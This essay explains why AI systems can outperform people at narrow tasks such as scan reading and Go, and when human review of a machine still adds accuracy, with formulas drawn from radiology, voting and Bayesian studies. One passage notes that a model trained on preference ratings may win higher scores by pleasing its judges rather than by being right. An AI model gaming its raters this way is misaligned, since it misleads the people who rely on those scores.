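# Why AI systems can surpass people at narrow tasks, and what that means for human roles

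## The argument and its terms

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence rely on a short argument about tasks. Once a computer can do a task, engineers can usually make it faster, more accurate and cheaper to run, and they have no reason to stop when it matches human performance. Past that point, a person who must approve each of its decisions may add only delay, or may introduce mistakes. Forecasters conclude that people will end up leaving such decisions to machines. This argument involves two separate questions, whether machines will surpass people at a task and whether people will still be useful afterwards, and evidence on one often settles little about the other.

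For example, when doctors suspect a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, they order a CT scan, and a radiologist searches the images for it. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of reading 600 such scans from hospitals in Xinjiang, China. Commercial software alone took about 11 seconds a scan, radiologists alone took 5.3 minutes, and radiologists who could see the software's findings took 2.6 minutes. Judged against the consensus of three senior radiologists, the software alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists using the software made 7.

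Those error totals need some caution. The same paper's accuracy rates for each hospital imply about 115 errors for the software, 61 for the radiologists and 43 for the two together. The two sets of figures also conflict on whether the software misses fewer clots than the radiologists do. The software was some 28 times faster than the radiologists, but in both sets of figures it was less accurate, and the radiologists did best when they could see its findings. The time saving may also be overstated, since the radiologists had already read the scans once unaided.

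### Speed, accuracy and efficiency

A narrow task is a bounded piece of work with stated inputs and outputs and a way to score the result. In reading a scan for clots, for example, the input is a set of images, the output is a yes or a no, and the result is scored against the panel's verdict. A machine can beat a person at such a task on three dimensions.

Speed means either latency, the time one decision takes, or throughput, the number of decisions made in a given time. If a hospital with one radiologist hires a second, its throughput doubles but each scan still takes five minutes to read, so extra staff don't help when each decision has to be made faster.

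Accuracy is the share of results that are right by an agreed standard. In the Xinjiang study, that standard was the senior radiologists' consensus, so no software could have scored higher than the panel. To show that a machine is more accurate than the best people, researchers need a standard other than those people's opinions, such as a biopsy or the patient's later history.

Efficiency is the cost of a correct result, including the cost of checking and of errors. A human check pays for itself when

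h < (e₁ − e₂) × L

where h is the cost of the check, e₁ the machine's error rate alone, e₂ the error rate with the check, and L the loss from one error. On the Xinjiang hospitals' accuracy rates, the radiologists' involvement removed 12 errors per 100 scans at 2.6 minutes a scan, or about 22 minutes of a radiologist's time for each error avoided. On the paper's own error totals the price is about 44 minutes. Either is cheap if the error is a missed clot. But suppose the software improved until the same check removed one error in a thousand scans. Each avoided error would then cost more than 43 hours of a radiologist's time. The check itself would be no worse than before, and its price per error caught would have gone up about a hundredfold or, on the paper's totals, sixtyfold.

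### The argument in four steps

1. A program that can do a narrow task can improve at it in speed, accuracy and efficiency. (Empirical.)
2. Nothing special stops the improvement at the human level. (Empirical, though with a theoretical case behind it.)
3. Where the machine is better and faster, a person's approval costs time and may cost accuracy. (The cost in time is close to true by definition. The cost in accuracy is empirical.)
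4. So people leave that decision to the machine. (Empirical as a forecast. As advice, it also needs a judgment about values.)

The claim that nothing special happens at the human level means only that human performance is not itself a barrier. There may still be other barriers, such as a shortage of data or a task so noisy that it is impossible to do much better than people already do.

Even if the first two premises are true and machines keep improving past people, the rest of the argument could still fail. A person who reviews a machine's answers changes the outcome only by overriding some of them, so the review raises accuracy if it corrects more errors than it creates. That can happen even when the person is less accurate than the machine, provided the person can tell which answers to change. In 2026, physicians still disagreed about whether doctors can do this. The Xinjiang scans don't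 test the point, because the software there was faster but not better.

When a person still has to read every image, the whole process moves at close to that person's pace, however fast the software runs. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, includes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which a person read each image with help from software. Average reading time fell from 14.8 seconds to 13.3.

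Payments show what can happen when that pace is too slow. Banks used to screen the payer and payee of each transfer against sanctions lists and then verify the matches. A recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) states that most flagged transfers turn out to be false alarms, and that banks cannot verify them within the ten seconds allowed for an instant transfer. Since 9 January 2025, payment providers may no longer run the EU sanctions check on instant transfers one payment at a time, according to *SEPA and instant payments*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. They screen daily instead, according to Finance Magnates' *SEPA Instant Payments*. The need for speed was enough to move the check away from the individual payment, without anyone having to show that a machine was better than a compliance officer at judging a suspicious name.

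Employers can also move the other way and require more human review. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to a 2026 Financial Times column that ran in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Such a rule can outlast the technical reason for it, since firms and governments also care about who is accountable for mistakes.

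### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated decision. They are familiar from the debate over robotic weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined them by how much human involvement a weapon needs before it fires. They apply to civilian work with little change.

A system has a human in the loop when a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. British radiology works this way. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that UK rules require a human operator to sign the final report on an image, even if software has already analysed it.

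A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An example is a defence system that fires at incoming munitions automatically while an operator monitors it and can call it off.

When a human is out of the loop, no one can step in before the machine's action takes effect. People can only set its limits beforehand or review its work afterwards. The company Oxipit has European approval for software that reports chest X-rays as free of abnormality with no radiologist involved. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could re-read a random sample of these X-rays. This would catch a pattern of errors, but usually too late to prevent any particular one.

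Whether a person is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on whether they have a real chance to intervene. An operator with two seconds to overrule a machine is, for most purposes, out of the loop, even if officially on it. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if an operator is nominally watching but the supervision is too limited to matter. Official terms can blur this distinction. In a follow-up briefing, Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

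### A task is smaller than a job

A job consists of many tasks and responsibility for how they fit together. A radiologist, for example, has to decide whether a chest X-ray is normal. Even for this seemingly narrow task, Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition of "normal", which can differ between a healthy young patient and an old one with chronic lung disease. The radiologist's work also continues after a correct answer, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even when the X-ray is normal.

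How much of the work can be automated is also uncertain. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays without a radiologist. The share of X-rays the software could set aside ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, with a weighted average of 42.3%. In the study that reported 99.8%, the software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, so that figure is little guide to how much work a hospital could safely hand over.

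Automating some tasks also changes the rest of the job. Nash and colleagues expect that radiologists who no longer see normal X-rays would face a higher proportion of hard cases and tire faster. They might also become worse at recognizing what is normal, and trainees would need special teaching lists to learn it. Somebody would have to audit the software. The number of automated tasks is therefore a poor guide to the number of jobs lost, although none of this shows that hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

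### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1950 ten psychologists set out to advise the US Air Navigation Development Board on what people should do in future air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), contains a comparison that engineers still call the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
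| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in sights and sounds | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
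| Judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors compared people with the machines of their day and warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might later build. The warning was justified, since software now competes with people at recognising patterns and at long-term storage. They also wrote that deciding to build a machine usually implies that it can do the job "better, faster, or more reliably" than a person, which comes close to the argument above. But they doubted that people could watch automatic equipment for long without losing attention, and proposed that machines monitor people instead.

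de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reduce the list to a rule: automate a function if the machine surpasses the person, and otherwise don't. They defend it as a fair approximation of how automation has gone. Critics whom they cite object to what they call the "substitution myth", the belief that a computer can take over one function and leave the rest of the work as it was. Others would rather ask how well a person and a machine do jointly than which of them wins. These objections leave machine progress alone and bear on what follows from it for the people involved.

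The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the much bolder prediction, in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), that computers with roughly human intelligence "will necessarily soar past it". His reason was that one machine can pass what it has learned to billions of others, whereas a person who learns French cannot download the skill into somebody else's head. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew up a longer list of such digital advantages. Copying is a strong reason to expect more throughput at lower cost, but a weaker reason to expect accuracy, because a million copies of a mediocre translator are still mediocre unless they also pool what each has learned. It does not justify Kurzweil's "necessarily". He was also writing about intelligence in general, and the case is easier to make for narrow tasks.

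In June 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders took a more commercial view in *Where AI Provides Value*, published in Schneier on Security. They name four advantages that lead people to use AI: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Scale is the ability to do in millions of places what a person does in one, as when software prices online advertisements thousands of times a second. Scope is the range of things one system can do, even if a specialist does each of them better. Sophistication is the number of interacting factors a system can take into account. They deliberately leave out accuracy, because they hold that a system can replace people by being merely good and fast, or adequate and easy to replicate. If they are right, people may leave a decision to a machine well before it is more accurate than they are, and the forecast in step 4 could come true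 even where the reasoning behind it fails. They add that handing over a task may also change it. High-frequency trading sped up the buying and selling of stocks, but it also made new strategies possible and brought new risks.

As of December 2026, the strongest general-purpose AI systems often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Results on a specialised task can still vary a lot between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, puts the average accuracy of software that reads breast scans without a radiologist at about 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but accuracy in a new screening programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. The review supports using such software as a second reader but finds no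 adequate evidence yet for letting it replace the radiologist.

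## Why a machine's performance can keep improving past the human level

People can barely change the size or speed of their brains, while engineers can give a program faster chips, train it again or let it compute for longer before it answers. That difference is the main theoretical reason to expect no special barrier at the human level, though it doesn't show that any particular program will reach that level.

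AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list of ten digital advantages from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Five concern hardware: faster components, faster internal signals, more components, more storage, and greater reliability, since microprocessors don't tire after a few hours' work. The other five concern software. Programmers can edit a program, copy it, give every copy the same goal, pass what one copy has learned to the rest, and add specialised modules that brains lack. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers much of the same ground and adds human handicaps, such as the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Some of these advantages matter little for narrow tasks. Software that reads scans gains a lot from copying, editing and faster chips, but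 nothing from sharing goals with its copies.

### Speed

Bostrom puts the peak speed of a neuron at about 200 Hz, or 200 cycles a second, and that of a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz, which is ten million times faster. This ratio compares neuron firings with clock cycles, neither of which is a thought, so it doesn't show that computers think ten million times faster than people.

The 2024 essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* adds up the delays in the hardware of its day. A graphics chip with a clock of about 1 GHz took at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, and about 100 microseconds to do so while making good use of the chip. A typical language model needed some 200 such multiplications in sequence to produce one token (a word or part of a word). At 100 microseconds each, they took 20 milliseconds, which gives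 50 tokens a second, not far from human reading speed. In a reply below the essay, its author estimates that the model is about twenty times as fast as a fast typist, while computers are at least ten billion times as fast as people at multiplying whole numbers. A machine's lead in speed can therefore shrink enormously as the task gets more complex.

Human speed is still no natural limit. The essayist Gwern points out that no law of nature obliges a human-level AI to think at a human pace. Faster hardware shortens each step. A smaller model with fewer layers has fewer steps to get through, usually at some loss of quality. Parallel copies raise throughput almost without limit, but they reduce latency only if the work can be split up. Sotala cites Amdahl's law for this:

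speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

where f is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of processors. If f is 90%, a thousand processors finish the job about 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can do better than 10. A required human approval belongs to the part that doesn't speed up, so if it takes a tenth of the original time, the gain can never exceed tenfold.

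AI can match people at a task while still being slower than they are. According to an essay on clock speeds, home computers in 1997 could play chess like the best humans, but only if given far more time. Some people nonetheless say that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than a person. This is partly because people rarely say that a computer "can" do something until it does so in a reasonable time. Phases when AI is capable but slow also tend not to last. On one production-planning benchmark that Sotala cites, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

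### Accuracy

A program that learns by imitating people can outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games, and gave each model only games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

A model trained on weak players can surpass them because they blunder in different ways. The good move is often the most common one in a position, even if each player sometimes misses it. A model that always plays the move it considers most likely is in effect taking a majority vote of its teachers. If it instead picks moves at random, in proportion to how often people play them, it copies their blunders too. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot beat its best teacher, at least in an idealised setting where all teachers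 count equally. Choosing the most likely move also did not let a model trained on players rated up to 1500 surpass them, probably because stronger players vary less in their moves and leave fewer errors to average out. As Zhang and colleagues stress, the result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two further routes. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, and so cover more fields than any one of them. It can also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. To test averaging, they trained a small language model on invented facts supplied by 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right. The model answered more than 80% of the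 questions correctly. However, the experts' errors were independent by design, and real people's errors often aren't.

Self-play does away with the human teachers. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go this way, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe:

1. A neural network with random settings looks at a position. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
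2. A search uses those outputs to explore how the game might continue, with 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds. The search usually picks better moves than the network does alone.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules of Go decide who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the search's choices and the winner more closely.
5. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle starts again.

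After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A person playing one game an hour without sleep would need about 560 years to play as many games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

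Self-play worked so well in Go because the rules determine the winner automatically, so the score remains correct however strong the players become. Few tasks can be scored this way. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, mention code with tests, proofs with a proof checker and numerical problems with an answer key, but note that a wrong program can still pass a finite set of tests.

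Search mattered just as much. A larger AlphaGo Zero, given five seconds a move, rated 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Its network alone, without search, rated 3,055, slightly below the early version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. A program can also play better by choosing more carefully which positions to search. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the successor program AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish. AlphaZero still won their match, because its network was better at judging which positions were worth examining.

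### Voting, and errors that every copy shares

Another way to raise accuracy is to ask the same program several times and take the most common answer. The answers differ because language models choose their words with some randomness. Suppose each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of five is right when three, four or five of the answers are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

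With 15 answers the figure is about 95%. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem. As *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) states it, a majority vote converges on the right answer as voters are added, provided each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent.

Now suppose one question in ten misleads every copy in the same way, perhaps because of a mistake in the training data. On the other nine, each copy is still right 70% of the time.

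| Answers in the vote | Independent errors on every question | One question in ten misleads every copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 15 | 95% | 85% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

No number of votes can raise accuracy above 90%, because the copies all give the same wrong answer to each misleading question. Enough votes will therefore beat the best person if that person scores 85%, but voting alone won't if they score 95%.

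Real models behave much like the right-hand column. Bay and Yearick analysed a small language model's answers to 500 competition mathematics problems, with 256 answers recorded for each problem. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Taking the most common answer raised this to 45%, and nearly all of the gain came from the first 64 answers. For 88% of the problems, at least one of the 256 answers was right. A perfect checker could have picked it out, nearly doubling the 45% score without any change to the model. When the model's most common answer is wrong, collecting more answers only makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

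The amount of independent information in a set of answers has a simple formula:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, *Model Capability Dominates* calculates that eight answers are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. Even a million are equivalent to only 3.3. Bay and Yearick point out that, strictly, the formula describes how precisely repeated answers measure a model's accuracy. The accuracy of a vote is limited by how often the most common answer is right. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem of correlated errors. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges whose errors were so correlated that the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges.

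More capable models may share more of their errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. In one, they matched 51% of the time instead of 38%. But reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models usually got wrong from 37% to 14%. Voting among a model's copies captured about the same fraction of the remaining room for improvement on the main mathematics test either way. Agreement among copies was nevertheless less of a safeguard on the problems the models still got wrong.

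### Cost

A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work. Copying a program costs nothing apart from the hardware to run it, as Sotala notes. The expense of training is therefore spread over every copy, although each answer still has a running cost.

That cost has also been falling fast, for reasons described in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Developers can use distillation, training a small model to imitate the output of a large one, which keeps much of the ability at a lower price. They can also train models to reason more briefly, and each generation of chips does more computation per dollar. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the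 total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold each year. That may be too optimistic, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other use, and very small models may never manage some kinds of work.

### Trading one for another

At any given moment, engineers can usually buy accuracy with time and money. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's model o3 on a set of visual puzzles at two levels of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results, with prices that it later revised:

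| | Less computation | More computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The extra computation raised the score by about 12 percentage points, at a cost of about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. Paying a person cost about $5 a puzzle. The cost rose about 175-fold but the time only elevenfold, presumably because many of the samples ran in parallel.

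Results like these make a single accuracy figure hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, discusses reporting either the score a system reaches for a fixed amount of money or the cost of reaching a fixed score. Developers can also choose how to divide computation between training and use. On a 9 × 9 board game, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that ten times more computation in training could replace about fifteen times more computation during play. The extra training is worthwhile only if the program will play many games.

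Over time, all three dimensions can improve together. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion ran on 176 graphics chips, while the much stronger AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). In a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that a newer OpenAI model had scored 90.5% on the puzzles at $11.64 each. It was more accurate than the expensive o3 run a year earlier and about 390 times cheaper.

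It is less clear how much recent progress depends on spending more per task. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, worries that AI systems are managing longer tasks only at rapidly growing expense. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion by capping what the AI could spend on a task at a fraction of the human cost. Even with the cap at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate kept doubling about every three months. Redwood's test is more direct because it excludes gains from spending beyond the cap.

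### Where improvement stops

Some outcomes are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster will often be wrong. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% chance of being back within a month and the other half have a 40% chance. With only that information, the best rule is to predict that nobody will return, which is right 75% of the time. A machine with the same information can therefore beat a person who scores 74% by at most one percentage point. But if a blood test splits the riskier half into two equal groups with chances of 70% and 10%, predicting that only the 70% group will return is right 85% of the time. The best possible accuracy depends on the information available, and it can be close to human performance or far above it. It may be higher for a machine that can take in more measurements than a person can.

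When a program learns from human labels, averaging can make it perform better than the typical labeller, as it did for the chess models, but it cannot correct a mistake that most labellers make. If nine radiologists in ten misread the same faint shadow, more labels will only teach the program to misread it more reliably. The human consensus is therefore the one clear limit tied to human performance, though it is often better than any one person. Engineers can avoid this limit if they find a score that doesn't depend on opinion.

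A business plan or a legal brief often has no answer key to provide a reliable score. Developers may then train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its ratings as the score. People's ability to judge the work then limits progress, but it can exceed their ability to do the work, since many readers can recognise a better brief than they could write. Past that limit, the program may still get higher ratings by pleasing the judges rather than by being right. Its true accuracy could stall below or above the human level.

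Voting among copies of a machine is limited to human-level performance only if the copies fail on the same questions as people. That is most likely when the copies learned their mistakes from people. Otherwise, the machine may do better than people overall while every copy fails on something a person finds easy. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders", a capturing sequence in Go that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

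The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that a model meets the same kinds of situation in use as in training. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, accuracy can drop below the human level without warning. Some models cope with new cases by combining what they know, as in the work of Abreu and colleagues, but the distilled models that make AI cheap tend to be more brittle, according to Epoch AI. Every copy of a model keeps making the same mistake until somebody notices. Retraining can often repair the damage, and engineers can then send the correction to every copy at once.

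## When a person still adds something to a better machine: the theory

A person who checks a machine's answers raises accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. This becomes harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the person could wrongly change.

### A rule for review

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. A machine is right with probability a. A reviewer looks at every answer, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides a share f of the right ones. Accuracy after review is

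a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than a only if

a < c / (c + f)

If the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the right answers, the threshold is 0.40 / 0.43, or about 93%.

| Accuracy of machine alone | Corrections per 10,000 answers | Wrong overrides per 10,000 answers | Accuracy after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 800 | 240 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 400 | 270 | 91.3% |
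| 95% | 200 | 285 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 40 | 297 | 96.4% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but review does harm in the last two because few errors remain to correct. To help the 99% machine, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors must spoil no more than about one in 250 of its right answers.

The rule counts every mistake equally, but mistakes often differ in severity. Suppose the machine's typical mistake is missing a tumour, while the reviewer's is ordering an unnecessary scan. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad, the threshold becomes 10c / (10c + f), or about 99.3%. Reviewing the 95% machine is then worthwhile, even though it lowers overall accuracy.

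But c is unlikely to stay at 40% as the machine improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI in fields where errors are costly, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If c fell to 20% while f stayed at 3%, the threshold would drop to 87%. Organisations can pay people to stay alert, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to do this rises sharply as the machine's errors become rarer.

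A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors in total. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI helps developers submit three times as many applications to a review agency. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives formal conditions for complementarity and concludes that it can emerge only when disagreements between the two are resolved in favour of whichever was right. Augmentation is a weaker result, requiring only that the person does better with the machine than without it. People can achieve that by copying a more accurate machine. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that it is then hard to see why a person should be involved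 at all, except for legal or ethical reasons.

Complementarity has limits as a goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers can establish it only afterwards, once they know the right answers. A human-AI pair also counts as complementary no matter how small its gain or how much extra time it takes.

### Information that the machine lacks

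The review rule takes the reviewer's skill as given. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, try to explain when advice from a machine helps a person and when it hurts. They split its effect into two parts:

gain from advice = value of the new information − penalty for misusing it

The value of information is how much it would reduce expected loss if used perfectly. For someone receiving advice, only the value it adds to their own information counts. The penalty is the extra loss from combining the two sources badly. This split between value and penalty is exact for squared error and some other common ways of scoring predictions. If the penalty is larger than the added value, the person would have done better without the advice.

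Combining two sources can help much more than you would expect from testing each one alone. In an example from the paper, one person in 1,000 has a rare disease. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the people who have it, and each wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. They draw on different evidence, so their errors are independent.

Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99,900 don't. The doctor flags 70 of the sick and 999 of the healthy, so a patient the doctor flags has a 70 in 1,069 chance of being sick, or about 6.5%. The same is true of a patient the machine flags. But both flag 49 of the sick (70% of 70) and only about 10 of the healthy (1% of 999), so a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being sick.

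If doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to be sick, neither source alone leads to any treatment, but the two together find about half the cases. A hospital that dropped the doctor because the machine was just as accurate would lose all this benefit.

The example depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the doctor and the machine look at the same X-ray and always flag the same people. The second flag then adds no information, and a patient with two flags still has only a 6.5% chance of being sick.

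### Overlap and double counting

Overlap is the share of the machine's information that the person already has. It is close to zero in the rare-disease example and 100% in the X-ray variant. Economists call it correlation neglect when someone ignores overlap and treats the machine's agreement as independent confirmation. In the X-ray variant, a doctor who did this would see two flags, put the chance of disease at 83.1% and start treatment, but 999 of every 1,069 patients treated would be healthy.

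To study the cases in between, Amin and colleagues picture the available evidence as a large pool of small clues. The person has some of them and the machine has others. Each clue adds the same amount of precision, so the strength of anyone's evidence is proportional to the number of clues they hold. A person with correlation neglect adds the machine's evidence to their own as if no clue appeared in both, and so counts the shared clues twice. Their expected squared error is

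1/T + 2λM/T², where T = K + P + M

K is the strength of what everyone knew beforehand, P is the strength of the person's own evidence, M is the strength of the machine's evidence, and λ is the overlap. The first term is the error that would remain if all the evidence were independent. The second is the error that the overlap adds, which is zero when λ is zero. The person alone has an expected error of 1/(K + P), and the machine alone has one of 1/(K + M).

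The overlap and the machine's strength determine which of the three errors is smallest. The table uses the paper's formulas with K and P both set to 1, so the machine's strength is expressed as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with machine is best | Machine alone is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (45%) | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Middle (67%) | Up to 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
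| High (85%) | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Whenever overlap is below one half, even a weak machine helps, because most of what it contributes is new to the person.

In the middle range, a weak machine makes the person worse because the harm from double counting outweighs the little new information the machine offers. A hospital with such a machine should not show its output to doctors until the machine improves. Once the machine is strong enough, the person and machine do best together, but after a little more improvement the machine does better alone.

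With these settings, the pair is never the best choice once overlap reaches 75%. The hospital should rely on the doctor alone until the machine becomes better, and then on the machine alone.

Overlap does not necessarily change as machines improve. If a new version picks up more clues from the same pool, it gains clues that people already use and clues that they don't in about the same proportion as before. Amin and colleagues therefore treat overlap as a property of the field of work. It can change if the machine gains a new source of information, such as another sensor, or if people start paying attention to different things.

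### Why automation wins in the end

In all three patterns, the machine alone eventually becomes the most accurate option. As the machine gains clues, the person has fewer that it lacks, but still counts the shared ones twice. At some point, the double counting reduces accuracy more than the person's remaining private clues improve it. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if machines keep improving and people's use of them doesn't.

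That conclusion depends on several assumptions, the most important being that people keep misusing the advice. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would never be less accurate than the machine, but they would stop adding anything once the machine had all their information.

The machine must also be able to get enough of that information. Suppose half of a doctor's clues come from the bedside and never reach any database, and the other half make up 20% of the clues the machine can use. The machine can then have at most 2.5 times as much evidence as the doctor. Under the paper's formula, with the same settings as in the table, the machine alone becomes the better choice only when it has about 3.1 times as much. So this doctor would remain useful indefinitely, despite double counting, unless somebody found a way to record what happens at the bedside.

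The model also compares accuracy alone. A hospital might drop the doctor earlier to save money, or keep one for legal reasons.

Finally, people may misuse advice in ways other than the model assumes. A follow-up paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), adds a measure of how much weight people give the machine. It applies the extended model to data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer. Overlap was small, about 7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13% for a weaker model from Meta. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect. The workers' larger mistake was to give the machine's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

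Underweighting the machine's advice is enough to produce the same outcome. In the extended model, a person who gives the machine a quarter of the proper weight does worse than the machine alone once its evidence is twice as strong as theirs, even with no overlap. GPT-4o alone did beat the workers who used it. So the prediction that automation overtakes the pair held for the stronger model, though mostly for a different reason from the one Amin and colleagues proposed. The workers were answering quiz questions, and professionals may weigh advice differently.

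Kong and colleagues show that when people double count, giving the machine less weight limits the harm from a weak machine but wastes more of a strong one, so telling people to trust the machine more is not always the remedy. At 90% overlap, a person who gives the machine half weight starts to benefit from it when it is 0.6 times as strong as they are, compared with 0.8 times at full weight. But at 50% overlap, the machine alone overtakes a person who gives it half weight when it is 1.41 times as strong as they are, compared with 1.62 times at full weight.

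### When nobody knows how good the machine is

The perfect user in these models knows how reliable the machine is and how its errors relate to their own. Real users often lack this knowledge, particularly when the machine is new or the task is unlike earlier ones. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a rational person without this knowledge can be sure of gaining from a machine's forecast.

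The answer depends on whether the person and the machine make errors in the same direction. If the machine tends to guess too high when the person guesses too low, the errors partly cancel. The person can then be sure to do better on average by adjusting their own forecast slightly towards the machine's. To do this, they need to know only that the machine's forecasts have at least some minimum correlation with the truth.

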